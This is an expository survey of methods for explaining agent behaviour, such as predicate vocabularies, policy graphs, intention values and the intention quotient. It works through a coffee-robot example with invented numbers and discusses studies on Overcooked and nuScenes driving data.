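Each extra predicate can double the number of simplified states. Ten predicates allow up to 1,024 states and twenty allow over a million, although many combinations never occur. With a fixed set of recordings, adding predicates leaves fewer observations for each state, and the situations that most need explaining are often rare. To reduce this problem, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest treating an unfamiliar state like the most similar known one, which in the simplest case is the one that differs in the fewest predicates. They also advise keeping the raw recordings, since people will probably want to change the predicates after seeing the first results.

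An algorithm can also choose the predicates. One approach fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that separates states in which the agent acts differently. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 17 works that imitate an opaque policy with a decision tree, more than for any other form of imitation. Another approach groups similar states into clusters. Both save labour, and a tree can find regions in which the agent always does the same thing. But the algorithm selects questions for how well they predict actions, so a user may not understand what they mean. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of a predicate called "sugar_high", whose threshold is whatever number the algorithm chose. For the coffee robot, a tree might test whether the brightness of one patch of the camera image exceeds 0.62. That patch could show the lamp on the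 coffee machine or sunlight on the wall.

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, start from the user's vocabulary instead. The user lists concepts that seem relevant to the task. For each concept, the researchers collect examples of situations where it holds and where it doesn't, and train a classifier to recognise it in the agent's states or its network's activations. In one test, seven graduate students tried a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and listed 38 concepts. The researchers kept the 32 that occurred most often, and the classifiers recognised them with an average accuracy of 99.34 per cent. Accuracy would probably be lower in a real office, where nobody can write a script that generates labelled examples.

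The method includes a test for missing concepts. Suppose a user asks why the robot didn't just press the button on the kitchen machine, and the press fails in a simulator. The program lists every concept that is absent from that situation, since the press might require any of them. It then samples similar situations in which the press works, and crosses off each concept that is absent from any of them. Say the robot had a cup and a card, and the only absent concepts were "Ann is in" and "the kitchen light is on". The press works in one sample where Ann is out and in another where the light is off, so the list is empty. The press must therefore require something that the user's vocabulary doesn't cover, such as water in the tank, and the program reports that the vocabulary is incomplete.

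This test would detect the earlier error about the shop's Friday closing time, because the simulated trip would fail and no available concept would explain the failure. But it would not detect a concept that merely accompanies the real condition. If the cleaner who fills the tank also always turns on the kitchen light, "the kitchen light is on" stays on the list, and the program gives it as the explanation.

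Sreedharan and colleagues assign a probability to each explanation. They assume that a concept the press doesn't require appears in successful presses about as often as it does elsewhere. If the light is on in half of all situations, ten successful presses with the light on multiply the odds that the press requires it by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If the light is on in 99 per cent of situations, even 100 such presses multiply the odds by less than 3. (These figures are invented and ignore classifier errors.) In experiments on Sokoban and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the search found the right concept every time, though for one very common concept the probability reached only about 0.51. But the cleaner's habits would violate the assumption, and the program would assign a high probability to the wrong concept.

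### A traffic light

An investigator with several candidate vocabularies needs some way to compare them. One common measure is *action entropy*, the average uncertainty about the next action that remains once one knows the simplified state:

Hₐ = −Σₛ P(s) Σₐ P(a | s) log₂ P(a | s)

The entropy of the action given the state is 0 bits if the state always determines the action, and 1 bit if the agent is equally likely to take either of two actions. A vocabulary with lower entropy can still be worse. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe a case in which the lower-entropy vocabulary loses the only decision that earns a reward.

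In their example, a traffic light is red 45 per cent of the time, yellow 50 per cent and green 5 per cent, whatever the agent does. The agent gets a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. Once trained, it moves left, down or right at random on red, always goes left on yellow, and always goes up on green. Suppose the vocabulary can contain only one predicate, either "the light is green" or "the light is red".

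With the predicate "the light is green", red and yellow merge into one state that takes up 95 per cent of the time. In this state the agent goes left with probability (0.50 + 0.15) / 0.95 = 0.684, and down or right with probability 0.158 each, so the action entropy is 1.216 bits. On green the action is certain, so the entropy averaged over both states is 0.95 × 1.216 = 1.155 bits.

The predicate "the light is red" merges yellow and green into one state. On red, the agent has three equally likely moves, so the entropy is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. In the merged state it goes left with probability 0.909 and up with probability 0.091, which gives 0.44 bits. Weighted by the probability of each state, the total is 0.45 × 1.585 + 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.955 bits. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report 0.89 and 0.71 for the two vocabularies. These figures don't follow from their formula and probabilities, but they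 rank the vocabularies in the same order.

Suppose a second agent acts on the probabilities in each graph. With "the light is green", it goes up on every green light and never on red, so it earns as much as the original. With "the light is red", it can't distinguish green from yellow and goes up on only one green light in eleven. This second vocabulary scores better on entropy because entropy weights each state by how often it occurs, and green is rare. Giving the two states equal weight fixes this case, with 0.61 bits against 1.01, but would mislead when the important decision is common.

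Entropy also counts every unpredictable move as equally bad, although the random moves on red do no harm. For a belief-desire model, it is better to start by listing the desires people might ask about and checking that the vocabulary can express each one. In this example, someone might ask whether the agent wants to go up on green and whether it wants to avoid going up on red. Neither predicate alone can express both desires, so the investigator needs both predicates.

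### What each action requires and achieves

In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019) treat the agent as a black box and find the pre-conditions and post-conditions of its actions by experiment.

With two actions and five predicates, there are 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, possible models. Before an action, a predicate may have to be true, may have to be false, or may not matter. The action can then make it true, make it false or leave it alone. Two of these nine combinations are redundant, because making a predicate true has no effect if it already had to be true, and the same goes for false. That leaves seven options for each of the ten pairs of action and predicate.

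A query consists of a starting situation and a list of actions. The agent carries out the list in a simulator as far as it can, and the program records how many steps succeeded and the final situation. The program deals with one detail at a time, such as whether pressing the button requires a cup. It sets up three partial models, in which the cup is required, forbidden or irrelevant, and looks for a query for which they predict different results. For example, it might take a situation in which pressing the button worked, remove only the cup and have the agent press the button again. If this now fails, the cup is neither forbidden nor irrelevant, and the program discards every full model that includes either possibility. Two actions and five predicates involve only 20 such details, so 40 eliminations are enough to single out one model from the 280 million.

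Programs that learn from recordings can't set up such comparisons. When Verma and colleagues ran some of them, the accuracy of the learned models rose and fell as data came in, because the programs treated predicates that happened to hold in the recordings as requirements. The query method converges on the correct model if the agent's actions follow fixed rules that the user's vocabulary can express. A gripper that drops one cup in twenty violates this condition. Papers from the same group in 2022 and 2023 extended the method to multi-step capabilities, such as fetching a cup, and to actions with random outcomes.

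A more basic limitation is that each query gives the agent instructions to follow, so the resulting model covers what the robot can do when ordered, not what its policy would choose. It would include that paying at the shop requires money, but not whether the robot ever goes there when Ann is in. It also describes the simulated world more than the robot's beliefs about it. Verma and colleagues note that if an agent has its own reliable simulator, the program could query that instead, and the model would then reflect the agent's own assessment. However, many learned policies don't contain such a simulator.

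Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*, use interventions to check action rules as well as to find them. Their program can replay recorded games and check whether the rules fit them. It can also save a game at some point, choose a sequence of actions that the agent may never have taken there, and compare the rules' predictions with what happens. The second test is stricter, since someone can always adjust rules afterwards to fit a recording. A language model proposes changes to the predicates and rules, and the program generally accepts a change if it improves the score, the answers to questions about the game or the predictions, without making the others much worse. The symbolic rules are the policy, so there is no gap between the policy and its description, but this only helps developers willing to do without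 a neural policy.

*One Life to Learn* (2025) presents a method that learns symbolic rules from a single episode in which the agent receives no goal or reward. The rules can include chance events, such as a zombie's movements in a game. They describe the environment, so for the coffee robot they would cover doors and machines but not what the robot is trying to do.

### From a policy to intentions

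Action rules don't show which sequences of actions belong together as plans. Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, give a simple method for extracting plans from a policy. They define an intention as a state the agent has committed to bringing about. Starting from the current state, one takes the action the policy prescribes, assumes its most likely outcome, and repeats this until the value of the state stops rising. The state reached is the intention, and the actions that led there are the plan. Continuing from that state gives the next intention.

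Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot values being at the desk at 8.1, in the corridor at 9 and at the coffee machine at 10, and that it values every state after the coffee less. The procedure starts at the desk, passes through the corridor and stops at the machine. The intention is to be at the machine, and the plan is to go into the corridor and then into the kitchen.

Simari and Parsons also prove that a BDI agent which always picks the best intention and the best plan will follow an optimal policy, as long as both break ties the same way. They describe their mappings as having theoretical rather than practical value, and point out that anyone who has an optimal policy can simply run it. That objection matters little for explanation, because the plan is meant for people to read.

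The procedure also depends on having a value for every state, and behaviour doesn't determine those values. For example, potential shaping with a potential of −5 in the corridor raises the corridor's value from 9 to 14 without changing the policy. The procedure then stops in the corridor and outputs going there as the robot's intention. It also tends to miss sub-goals. The state's value normally keeps rising as the robot picks up its staff card, so the procedure returns one long plan for coffee with no separate intention to get the card.

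Simari and Parsons suggest grouping states, for instance by treating all positions in a room as one state. The plan then becomes "corridor, kitchen" instead of a list of wheel movements. They also describe the reverse mapping, from plans to a policy. It gives the states along a plan steadily increasing values, uses a standard algorithm to fill in values for the other states, and chooses the best action in each. An investigator could check the extracted plans by turning them back into a policy and seeing where it differs from the original.

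### Plans and conditions from logs

Logs can show the order of steps without any estimate of value. *Process mining* reconstructs how an organisation works from its computer records. *Agent Miner* (Tour, Polyvyanyy and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that models each participant separately. Each log entry gives a time, a case, an activity and an agent. In the paper's invented clinic, the cases are patients and the agents are doctors. The algorithm cuts each patient's history wherever the work passes from one doctor to another. It then builds a model of what each type of doctor does and another of the handovers.

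On 32 patient histories, the combined model had 155 nodes and links, compared with 175 for a standard algorithm. Its precision was 0.37, compared with 0.16, meaning it allowed fewer sequences that never occurred. On nine sets of real business records, neither algorithm was consistently better.

In the clinic, one doctor's model contains a check-up, then an analysis, then either a prescription or a discharge. This is enough to build the sequences and choice points of a goal-plan tree, but not the conditions, because the choice between prescribing and discharging depends on the results of the check-up, which aren't in the log. Somebody also has to divide the record into named activities beforehand, which is a large part of the work for a robot that makes thousands of small movements. For agents built on language models, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists four uses of log mining,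 none of which requires knowing the agent's reasons: finding abnormal behaviour, diagnosing failures, assessing how a task was carried out and judging trustworthiness.

Alelaimat, Ghose and Dam (2023), in *Mining and Validating Belief-Based Agent Explanations*, try to recover the conditions for each action. They merge a BDI program's logs of actions and newly acquired beliefs chronologically, then search for rules of the form "these beliefs, then this action". They keep a rule if it occurs often enough (its *support*) and if the action follows the beliefs reliably enough (its *confidence*).

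Their example is a program piloting a plane. The engine fails during take-off, at a speed where the program's code allows it either to stop or to continue. It stopped on one flight and took off on another. The coded condition is the same for both plans, so it can't explain the difference. The mined rules also record that the runway was dry with a crosswind when the program stopped, and wet with a headwind when it took off. That could well be the reason, since a wet runway makes braking harder. But with only one flight of each kind, any other difference between the two days would explain the choice equally well.

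Alelaimat and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 synthetic runs of a firefighting program. When they required 100 per cent confidence, 89 per cent of the mined explanations were correct, but the method found only 57 per cent of the true ones. At 80 per cent confidence, 82 per cent were correct and the method found 85 per cent of the true ones. They note that one source of error is that the method looks for beliefs acquired just before an action, while the relevant belief may date from before the plan began.

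A learned policy has no log of beliefs. An investigator can use a log of predicates instead, but the mined conditions then describe the office, which may not match what the robot registered about it. The method also leaves out goals and preferences, so the investigator has to infer them from the pattern of choices.

### Two hundred coffee runs

An invented log of 200 coffee runs illustrates how to derive conditions and preferences together. The robot had its staff card on every run, so it could always enter the kitchen.

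| Situation | Runs | Went to office | Went to shop | Went to kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann in, robot has money | 80 | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Ann out, robot has money | 60 | 0 | 57 | 3 |
| Ann out, robot has no money | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

We find the conditions by comparing rows that differ in a single predicate. When the robot has money, office trips fall from 76 in 80 with Ann in to none with Ann out, so the office option seems to require Ann to be in. When Ann is out, shop trips fall from 57 in 60 with money to none without it, so the shop option seems to require money.

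A cruder program might list everything that held before every office trip. Its rule for the office option would then also require money and a staff card, although Ann's coffee is free. Nothing in the log contradicts this rule, because the robot had money in every run where Ann was in. The log also contains no evidence that the kitchen requires a card, because the robot always had one.

Preferences come from the runs in which the robot had a choice, so the 60 kitchen trips without money are no evidence of one, since it had nowhere else to go. With all three options open, the robot chose the office over the shop by 76 to 4. With Ann out, it chose the shop over the kitchen by 57 to 3. Both ratios are 19 to 1, which under the exponential formula with β = 1 is a difference of ln 19, or about 2.9 points. This estimate is rough because, with only 80 runs, the robot's long-run share of office trips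 could plausibly be anywhere from 88 to 98 per cent, which puts the difference between about 2 and 3.9 points.

Winikoff writes a valuing as a pair of options with the preferred one on the right, so the log gives "shop < office" and "kitchen < shop". Together with the conditions, these produce explanations such as "the robot went to the shop because Ann was out, it had money, and it preferred shop coffee to kitchen coffee".

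This assumes that the robot was choosing freely. A fixed rule of trying the office, then the shop, then the kitchen predicts 193 of the 200 runs without any valuings. The seven exceptions may also have a cause outside the vocabulary, such as the trolley in front of the robot's locker. If Ann had a visitor on all four shop trips made while she was in, the robot's preference for the office is stronger than 19 to 1.

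Now suppose Ann works only in the mornings. All 80 runs with Ann there took place before noon, and the other 120 took place in the afternoon. "Ann is in" and "it is before noon" are true in exactly the same runs, so no algorithm can tell from this log whether the robot goes to the office because Ann is there or because it is morning. A decision tree would pick one arbitrarily. The test for missing concepts wouldn't help, because the vocabulary already accounts for the pattern. Another 2,000 runs on the same timetable would only make the investigator more confident in whichever explanation they had chosen.

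Suppose Ann is sometimes ill, so that 20 of the 120 runs without her took place in the morning, and the robot didn't go to the office in any of those 20. This rules out the time of day as the only condition. But the robot might still require both Ann's presence and the morning, and there are no runs with Ann in the office after noon to test this.

*From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026) calls event logs "partial, policy-shaped traces", and the robot's policy can shape this log too. If the predicates come from the robot's own camera, and the robot never passes Ann's door after lunch, the log will contain no afternoon sightings of Ann, even on days when she stays late.

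The investigator can test whether the time of day is a condition by asking Ann to stay for a few afternoons, or by setting up the same situation in a simulator, with money in the robot's account. If the robot goes to the office, the time of day probably isn't a condition. If it goes to the shop, something about the afternoon may affect its choice. A single shop trip is weak evidence, because the robot went to the shop on one run in twenty even when Ann was in. At that rate, three runs in a row would all end at the shop by chance only about once in 8,000 sets of three.

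## Inferring desires and intentions from observed behaviour

Every run in the log of 200 coffee runs had a known destination, but an observer who meets the robot halfway down a corridor doesn't know where it is going. The robot may be fetching coffee, heading for its charger or going nowhere in particular, and the observer can only compare what it is doing now with what it has done before.

Policy graphs use recordings of a robot's behaviour to estimate how likely it is, from its current state, to go on to do a particular thing, such as pressing the button on a coffee machine. If the probability is high enough, the observer says that the robot intends to do it. The method needs no access to the robot's network, reward or training history. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues set it out in 2024, and *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) gave cleaner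 definitions and a worked example.

### From recordings to a graph

Once a program has translated the recordings into predicates, it counts what followed each situation. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 moments with the robot in the corridor, and in 700 of them it was at the coffee machine a moment later. The graph then gives a probability of 0.7 for moving from "corridor" to "machine". Each edge also carries the action that the robot took, and its probability is the product of two factors:

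P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

The first factor is the policy, which describes the robot. The second is the chance that action a leads from s to s′, which describes the world. The program also stores P(s), the share of recorded moments the robot spent in situation s.

Every number is a count, so anyone who doubts one can look up the recordings behind it. Gimenez-Abalos (2024), in *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour*, notes that a machine-learning model might handle large numbers of situations better, but its explanations could be less reliable because they would lose this link to the evidence.

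The probability of a longer sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. This assumes that what happens next depends only on the present situation, not on how the robot got there. The assumption fails if the predicates leave out something important. Without a predicate for carrying a full cup, for example, the trip to the kitchen and the trip back pass through the same "corridor" node. The robot may almost always go on to the machine on the way out and almost never on the way back, but the graph gives the same middling probability of going on to the machine for both trips.

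### Desires and intention values

The graph doesn't contain desires, so a person has to propose them and test them against the graph. A desire d consists of a set of situations S_d and an action a_d that fulfils the desire in any of them. For a kitchen robot's desire to make coffee, S_d could be all situations in which the robot is at the coffee machine with an empty cup, and a_d would be pressing the button.

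As a first check on a proposed desire, we can measure how often the robot is in S_d and how often it performs a_d when it is there. If the robot regularly stands at the machine with a cup but never presses the button, it probably doesn't want coffee.

These figures give no information about the rest of the robot's day, most of which it spends away from the machine. The *intention value* I_d(s) extends the desire backwards to other situations. It is the probability that the robot, starting from s, will eventually fulfil d:

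I_d(s) = Σₚ P(p) × P(a_d | last situation of p)

The sum runs over every path p that leads from s to a situation in S_d without fulfilling the desire on the way. P(p) is the product of the probabilities along the path.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot's graph looks like this:

| From | What happens next | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | reaches the machine | 0.7 |
| Corridor | waits in the corridor | 0.1 |
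| Corridor | wanders off for good | 0.2 |
| Machine | presses the button | 0.9 |
| Machine | wanders off for good | 0.1 |

At the machine, the intention value for coffee is 0.9. From the corridor, the robot can reach the machine by infinitely many paths, because it can wait any number of times before moving on. Going straight there and pressing the button has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Waiting once first has probability 0.063, waiting twice 0.0063, and so on. The total is 0.63 / (1 − 0.1) = 0.7.

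A large graph has too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards. It starts at the machine with 0.9 and finds every situation from which the robot has moved to the machine. One is the corridor, which receives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The corridor also leads to itself, so it receives a further 0.063, then 0.0063, then 0.00063. The next contribution would be 0.000063, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.0001, so the algorithm stops with a value of 0.69993.

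The algorithm never passes a contribution back through a step that fulfils the desire. If it did, a robot that fetches coffee every hour would get credit for all its future cups. The result would be an expected number of cups, which can exceed 1, rather than a probability.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe intentions as desires that one expects the agent to fulfil soon, but the formula does not depend on time. A robot that waits in the corridor for an hour before getting coffee has the same intention value as one that goes straight to the machine.

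### The commitment threshold

People may read too much into an intention value of 0.1. The method therefore includes a *commitment threshold*, the lowest value at which the observer is willing to say that the robot intends something. A sceptical observer sets a high threshold.

The threshold affects two measures. *Coverage* is the share of time in which the observer can ascribe some intention to the robot, and *reliability* is the share of ascribed intentions that the robot goes on to fulfil. Suppose the robot spends 50 per cent of its time in the corridor, 35 per cent at the machine and 15 per cent elsewhere, where its intention value for coffee is zero.

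With a threshold of 0.5, the observer ascribes an intention in the corridor and at the machine. Coverage is 0.50 + 0.35 = 0.85. Reliability is the average intention value over those two situations, weighted by the time spent in each: (0.50 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.9) / 0.85 = 0.78. With a threshold of 0.8, the observer ascribes an intention only at the machine. Reliability rises to 0.9, but coverage drops to 0.35, and the observer can't explain what the robot does in the corridor.

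A poor model can still score well on both measures. Reliability can't fall below the threshold, because it is an average of values that all reach it. It is also calculated from the graph's own probabilities, so if the graph merges the outward and return trips, its reliability will be wrong too. Checking the ascribed intentions against new recordings would be a stricter test. Coverage can only rise as people add desires. For example, a desire to roll forwards would cover most of the robot's day but explain very little of its behaviour.

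### Asking what, how and why

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues provide algorithms for three questions.

The simplest question is "What do you intend to do?" The algorithm lists every desire whose intention value reaches the threshold. In the corridor, it returns coffee at a threshold of 0.5 and nothing at 0.8. The values for different desires don't have to add up to 1, so the list can contain several intentions.

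One version of the algorithm answers "How do you plan to do it?" by repeatedly moving to the next situation with the highest intention value until the robot can fulfil the desire. From the corridor, it returns "go to the machine, press the button", along with the predicates that change at each step. This answer is optimistic because it leaves out everything that might go wrong. A second version samples possible futures at random, counting a future as a success if the robot reaches a situation in S_d and as a failure if the intention value drops below the threshold. In the coffee graph, about 78 per cent of the samples would reach the machine, and in the rest the robot would wander off.

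To answer "Why do you do this?", the algorithm compares the intention value before an action with the expected value after it. Suppose the robot wanders off into a side passage, and going to the machine then raises the value from 0.7 to 0.9. The answer is that this action furthers the intention to get coffee by 0.2. If an action isn't expected to raise any intention value, the algorithm treats it as a possible gamble, like buying a lottery ticket. It then reports how likely the action is to help and what the intention value would be if it did. If these figures are also unconvincing, the observer classes the action as unintentional.

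Under this rule, a robot that always takes the same action in a given situation gets no credit for its steps towards the machine. The value before the action is already an average over everything the robot does in that situation, so if it only ever takes one action there, the expected increase is exactly zero. The explanation then has to rely on the figures meant for gambles. In one of the 2024 examples, the answer includes a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of just 0.01.

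Comparing an action with a specific alternative is more informative. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest asking "why" about both actions and comparing the answers. This works only if the robot has taken both actions in that situation, because the graph has no data on anything the robot never tried.

### Soup deliveries in Overcooked

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players cook onion soup together. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and deliver it to a serving counter, which is the only step that scores points.

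The researchers studied two pairs of trained agents. One pair had learned by playing together. In the other, one agent imitated human players and its partner was trained to work with it. As a baseline, they replaced one agent in the first pair with a player that acted at random. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps, and proposed three kinds of desire: to put an onion in an empty pot, to add one to a pot that already had some, and to deliver soup.

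At a threshold of 0.5, the best result was 77 per cent coverage with 91 per cent reliability, for an agent in a layout where a counter separates the players. The pots and the serving counter were on this agent's side. Its partner could only pass onions and dishes across, so it could never fulfil any of the three desires, and the graph explained none of its behaviour. The researchers suggest adding desires such as placing an onion on the counter.

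In a cramped layout with one pot, the agents that specialised in delivering soup had about 15 per cent coverage, because they seemed idle most of the time. The few intentions that the observer could ascribe to them were very reliable. The random player had an intention value above the threshold less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but its intentions were also very reliable, because in a few situations even random button presses will probably deliver the soup eventually. Coverage therefore distinguishes the trained agents from the random player.

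The first checks on a desire also revealed that one agent had failed to learn. In one layout, the agent trained to work with the human imitator never reached a situation where it could fulfil any of the desires. The pair scored about 102 points on average, but the human imitator did all the work.

The study also compared four vocabularies. The smallest covered what the agent was holding, the state of the pots and the next move towards each item. The others added what the partner was holding, where the partner was, or both. To test how much each vocabulary captured, the researchers had a copy of the agent act on the graph's probabilities. In the layout with the dividing counter, the copy of the human imitator's partner scored 108 points less than the original when the vocabulary left out the partner's position. That was the pair's entire average score, so the copy presumably delivered nothing.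 With the partner's position included, it did about as well as the original. Yet coverage and reliability hardly differed between the four vocabularies, so a graph can score well on both measures while missing information the agent needs for its task.

In one example from the 2025 paper, an agent in the cramped layout is holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup, but its intention value for delivering soup is only 0.505. When the algorithm is queried about how the agent will deliver the soup, its answer is that the agent will collect the soup, move right, move down and hand it over. The value rises to 0.82 after the first step, then to 0.89 and 1. The researchers attributed the low starting value to the partner, which was standing near the dishes. The partner often picks one up too, and the agent then tends to abandon its own delivery.

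The intention values can also help find faults when the researchers plot them over an episode. A long stretch without any intention above the threshold suggests that the list of desires is incomplete or that the agent has nothing useful to do. If an intention stays high for a long time without being fulfilled, the agent may have a conflicting intention or a defect, or the vocabulary may be missing a predicate.

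In one episode, the agent had no intention above the threshold from about step 200 to step 280. Both pots were full of soup, but the agent needed a dish, and its partner kept passing it onions instead. Some time after step 300, the agent got stuck beside the serving counter with soup in its hands. It alternated between trying to interact with an onion on the dividing counter and turning away. The researchers suspect that it had learned to keep this counter clear and had never seen an onion there while carrying soup. The plot showed them which part of the episode to watch, but not what caused the problem.

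### Real driving

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to 830 scenes of about twenty seconds each from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from a car driving in cities. Despite the paper's title, the drivers were people, according to HPAI-BSC, the research group behind the method. The study therefore tests policy graphs on messy real-world data, but not on a learned policy.

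The vocabulary had eleven predicates, covering matters such as speed, lane position and whether a pedestrian or stop sign was ahead. The list of desires included safe ones, such as keeping in lane or braking for pedestrians at a crossing, and unsafe ones, such as driving past a stop sign without braking. The results at a threshold of 0.5 were:

| Desire | Coverage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
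| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Any desire at all | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Letting pedestrians cross at a crossing | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignoring a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

Keeping in lane accounts for most of the coverage. The unsafe desires add only 0.3 percentage points to the total, so nearly every moment with an unsafe intention also had a safe one. For example, a car that drives straight past a stop sign is also keeping in its lane. The overall figures therefore give little idea of how well the method explains the moments that matter most for safety.

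For the unsafe desires, "intention" also has a broader meaning than usual. An intention to ignore a stop sign here means only that the car will probably pass the sign without braking. A driver who hasn't seen the sign therefore gets the same label as one who has seen it and doesn't care. People wouldn't say that the first driver intended to ignore the sign, since a driver has to be aware of a sign to intend to ignore it.

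Some results reflected the data more than how the car drove. In scenes recorded at night, the car never had an intention to stop at a stop sign or to ignore one. Montese and colleagues suggest that the sensors or labels may be at fault, or that the night scenes came from areas without stop signs. In another scene, the intention to change lanes appeared later than the actual manoeuvre, a delay they traced to a lane divider missing from the map.

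That scene also illustrates the most common criticism of the method, that people have to propose the desires. During the lane change, another car cut in and the driver braked hard. The graph then gave an intention value of 0.589 for changing lanes to the right. When the researchers asked why the car braked, the best answer was that braking had a 0.2 probability of furthering a change to the *left*, by 0.008. The obvious reason was to avoid a collision, but that wasn't among the proposed desires.

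Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues defend relying on people to propose desires. They argue that an algorithm searching for desires could pick up coincidences, and users would then have to work out why anyone would want what it found. Users already understand the desires they propose themselves, and the graph can show that a proposal is wrong. This approach guards well against false desires but less well against missing ones. Stretches without any intention do suggest that a desire is missing, but the braking incident would not have stood out in this way because the intention to change lanes was above the threshold at that moment.

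### Wanting and being able

A second criticism, from Montese, is that the intention value depends both on the agent's choices and on how the environment responds to them. A high value may therefore mean that the robot is strongly drawn to coffee, or only that coffee is easy to get.

To separate the two, Montese proposes a *potential intention*, the highest intention value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. The robot in the corridor has an intention value of 0.7. If it wanders off because it chooses to turn into a side passage, it could reach the machine every time by never turning. It could also press the button every time, so its potential intention is 1.

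Now suppose the robot never chooses to wander off from the corridor. It chooses "go" with probability 0.9 and "wait" with probability 0.1, but the floor is slippery. When it chooses "go", it reaches the machine seven times in nine and otherwise slides into the side passage. The observed movements are the same as before, since 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7 and 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.2. But even a robot that did everything it could to get coffee would succeed only 7/9 of the time, so the potential intention is about 0.78. The actual value of 0.7 is close to that limit, and the gap comes from the one visit to the machine in ten when the robot doesn't press the button. Waiting doesn't lower the value, because the formula has no deadline.

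A related test compares the agent with the worst possible policy as well as the best. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, presents it as a way to assess responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. The *scope of agency* is the difference between the highest and lowest probability of the outcome that any policy could achieve. The *intention quotient* places the agent's own policy between these extremes:

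(P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

In the coffee example, P_min is 0, because the robot could simply wait in the corridor forever.

| | Robot chooses to wander off | Robot slips |
|---|---|---|
| Intention value in the corridor | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Potential intention | 1 | 0.78 |
| Scope of agency | 1 | 0.78 |
| Intention quotient | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The lower limit matters when an outcome is hard to avoid. Suppose the only route to the charger passes a sensor that starts the coffee machine. The robot will set off the sensor with probability at least 0.95 whatever it does, and with probability 1 if it tries to. If the real robot sets it off with probability 0.96, its intention value is high, at 0.96 out of a possible 1, but its scope of agency is only 1 - 0.95 = 0.05 and its intention quotient is only 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2. The 2023 paper treats any judgement about intention as very weak when the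 scope of agency is very low.

The test uses two thresholds for the intention quotient. A value above the upper threshold is evidence of intentional behaviour, provided the scope of agency is large enough, and a value below the lower one is evidence of non-intentional behaviour. When the result is inconclusive, the method generates variations on the original scenario and examines what the agent would have done in them. Unlike a policy graph, this requires a model of the environment and a way to find out how the agent would act in situations that never occurred.

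### Outcomes that the agent doesn't care about

Neither potential intention nor the intention quotient can distinguish a goal from a side effect. Suppose the corridor lights come on whenever the robot drives to the coffee machine. If someone proposes that the robot desires to switch on the lights, its intention value for that desire will be high. The robot could have kept the lights off by staying where it was, so its scope of agency is large.

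Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) address this in *The Reasons that Agents Act* with a causal definition of intention. Roughly, an agent acts to bring about an outcome if it would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway. To apply this to the robot, an investigator could leave the corridor lights on all day. If the robot still drives to the machine, it wasn't going there for the lights. The investigator could then hand the robot a full cup in the corridor. If it turns round, coffee was probably the reason for the trip. Ward and colleagues use their definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models from behaviour. Because the test requires an intervention, recordings of ordinary days may not be enough.

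*Goal recognition* is another way to infer what an agent wants. It starts with a list of possible goals and compares how well the agent's actions fit each one, usually assuming that agents take efficient routes. Suppose the robot, on leaving the lift, would turn left with probability 0.9 if it were heading for the kitchen and 0.2 if it were heading for the shop (these numbers are invented). If both goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing it turn left raises the probability that it is heading for the kitchen to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82.

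This calculation needs no recordings of earlier trips, so an observer can use it on a robot they have never seen. But they have to assume how a robot with a given goal would behave, as in inverse reinforcement learning. A policy graph uses recordings of the robot's behaviour instead of this assumption. If the robot always takes a pointless detour on its way to the kitchen, goal recognition may treat the detour as evidence that it isn't going for coffee, whereas a policy graph will show that trips with this detour usually end at the coffee machine.

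Goal recognition in this form also treats the goals as alternatives, since their probabilities must add up to 1. It therefore can't represent a robot that wants both to get coffee and to deliver a letter on the way. Policy graphs can ascribe both intentions to the robot, but they calculate the value for each intention separately, so they can't show how the robot balances the two.

### Priorities and the ladder of intentions

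Research on policy graphs places questions about an agent on a *ladder of intentions*, where each level contains the causes of the one below. At the bottom is an action, which the agent took because of its policy and what it perceived. The policy depends on the agent's desires and on information about what its actions do. Above these are the priorities that determine which desire the agent pursues, and at the top are the designer's intentions.

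HPAI-BSC explains that the same scheme can describe different systems, including BDI programs, reinforcement learning agents and agents built on language models. At each level, a user can ask what something was meant to achieve, which beliefs made it seem a good way to do so, and why the agent held those beliefs. For example, a user might ask the coffee robot why it went to the kitchen, why it expected to find coffee there and what that expectation was based on. All three questions can be answered from a policy graph, but the "beliefs" in the answers are the graph's transition probabilities. HPAI-BSC says that the method doesn't assume that the agent itself keeps track of what it is said to desire. The answers therefore fit Dennett's view of belief and desire better than the realist one.

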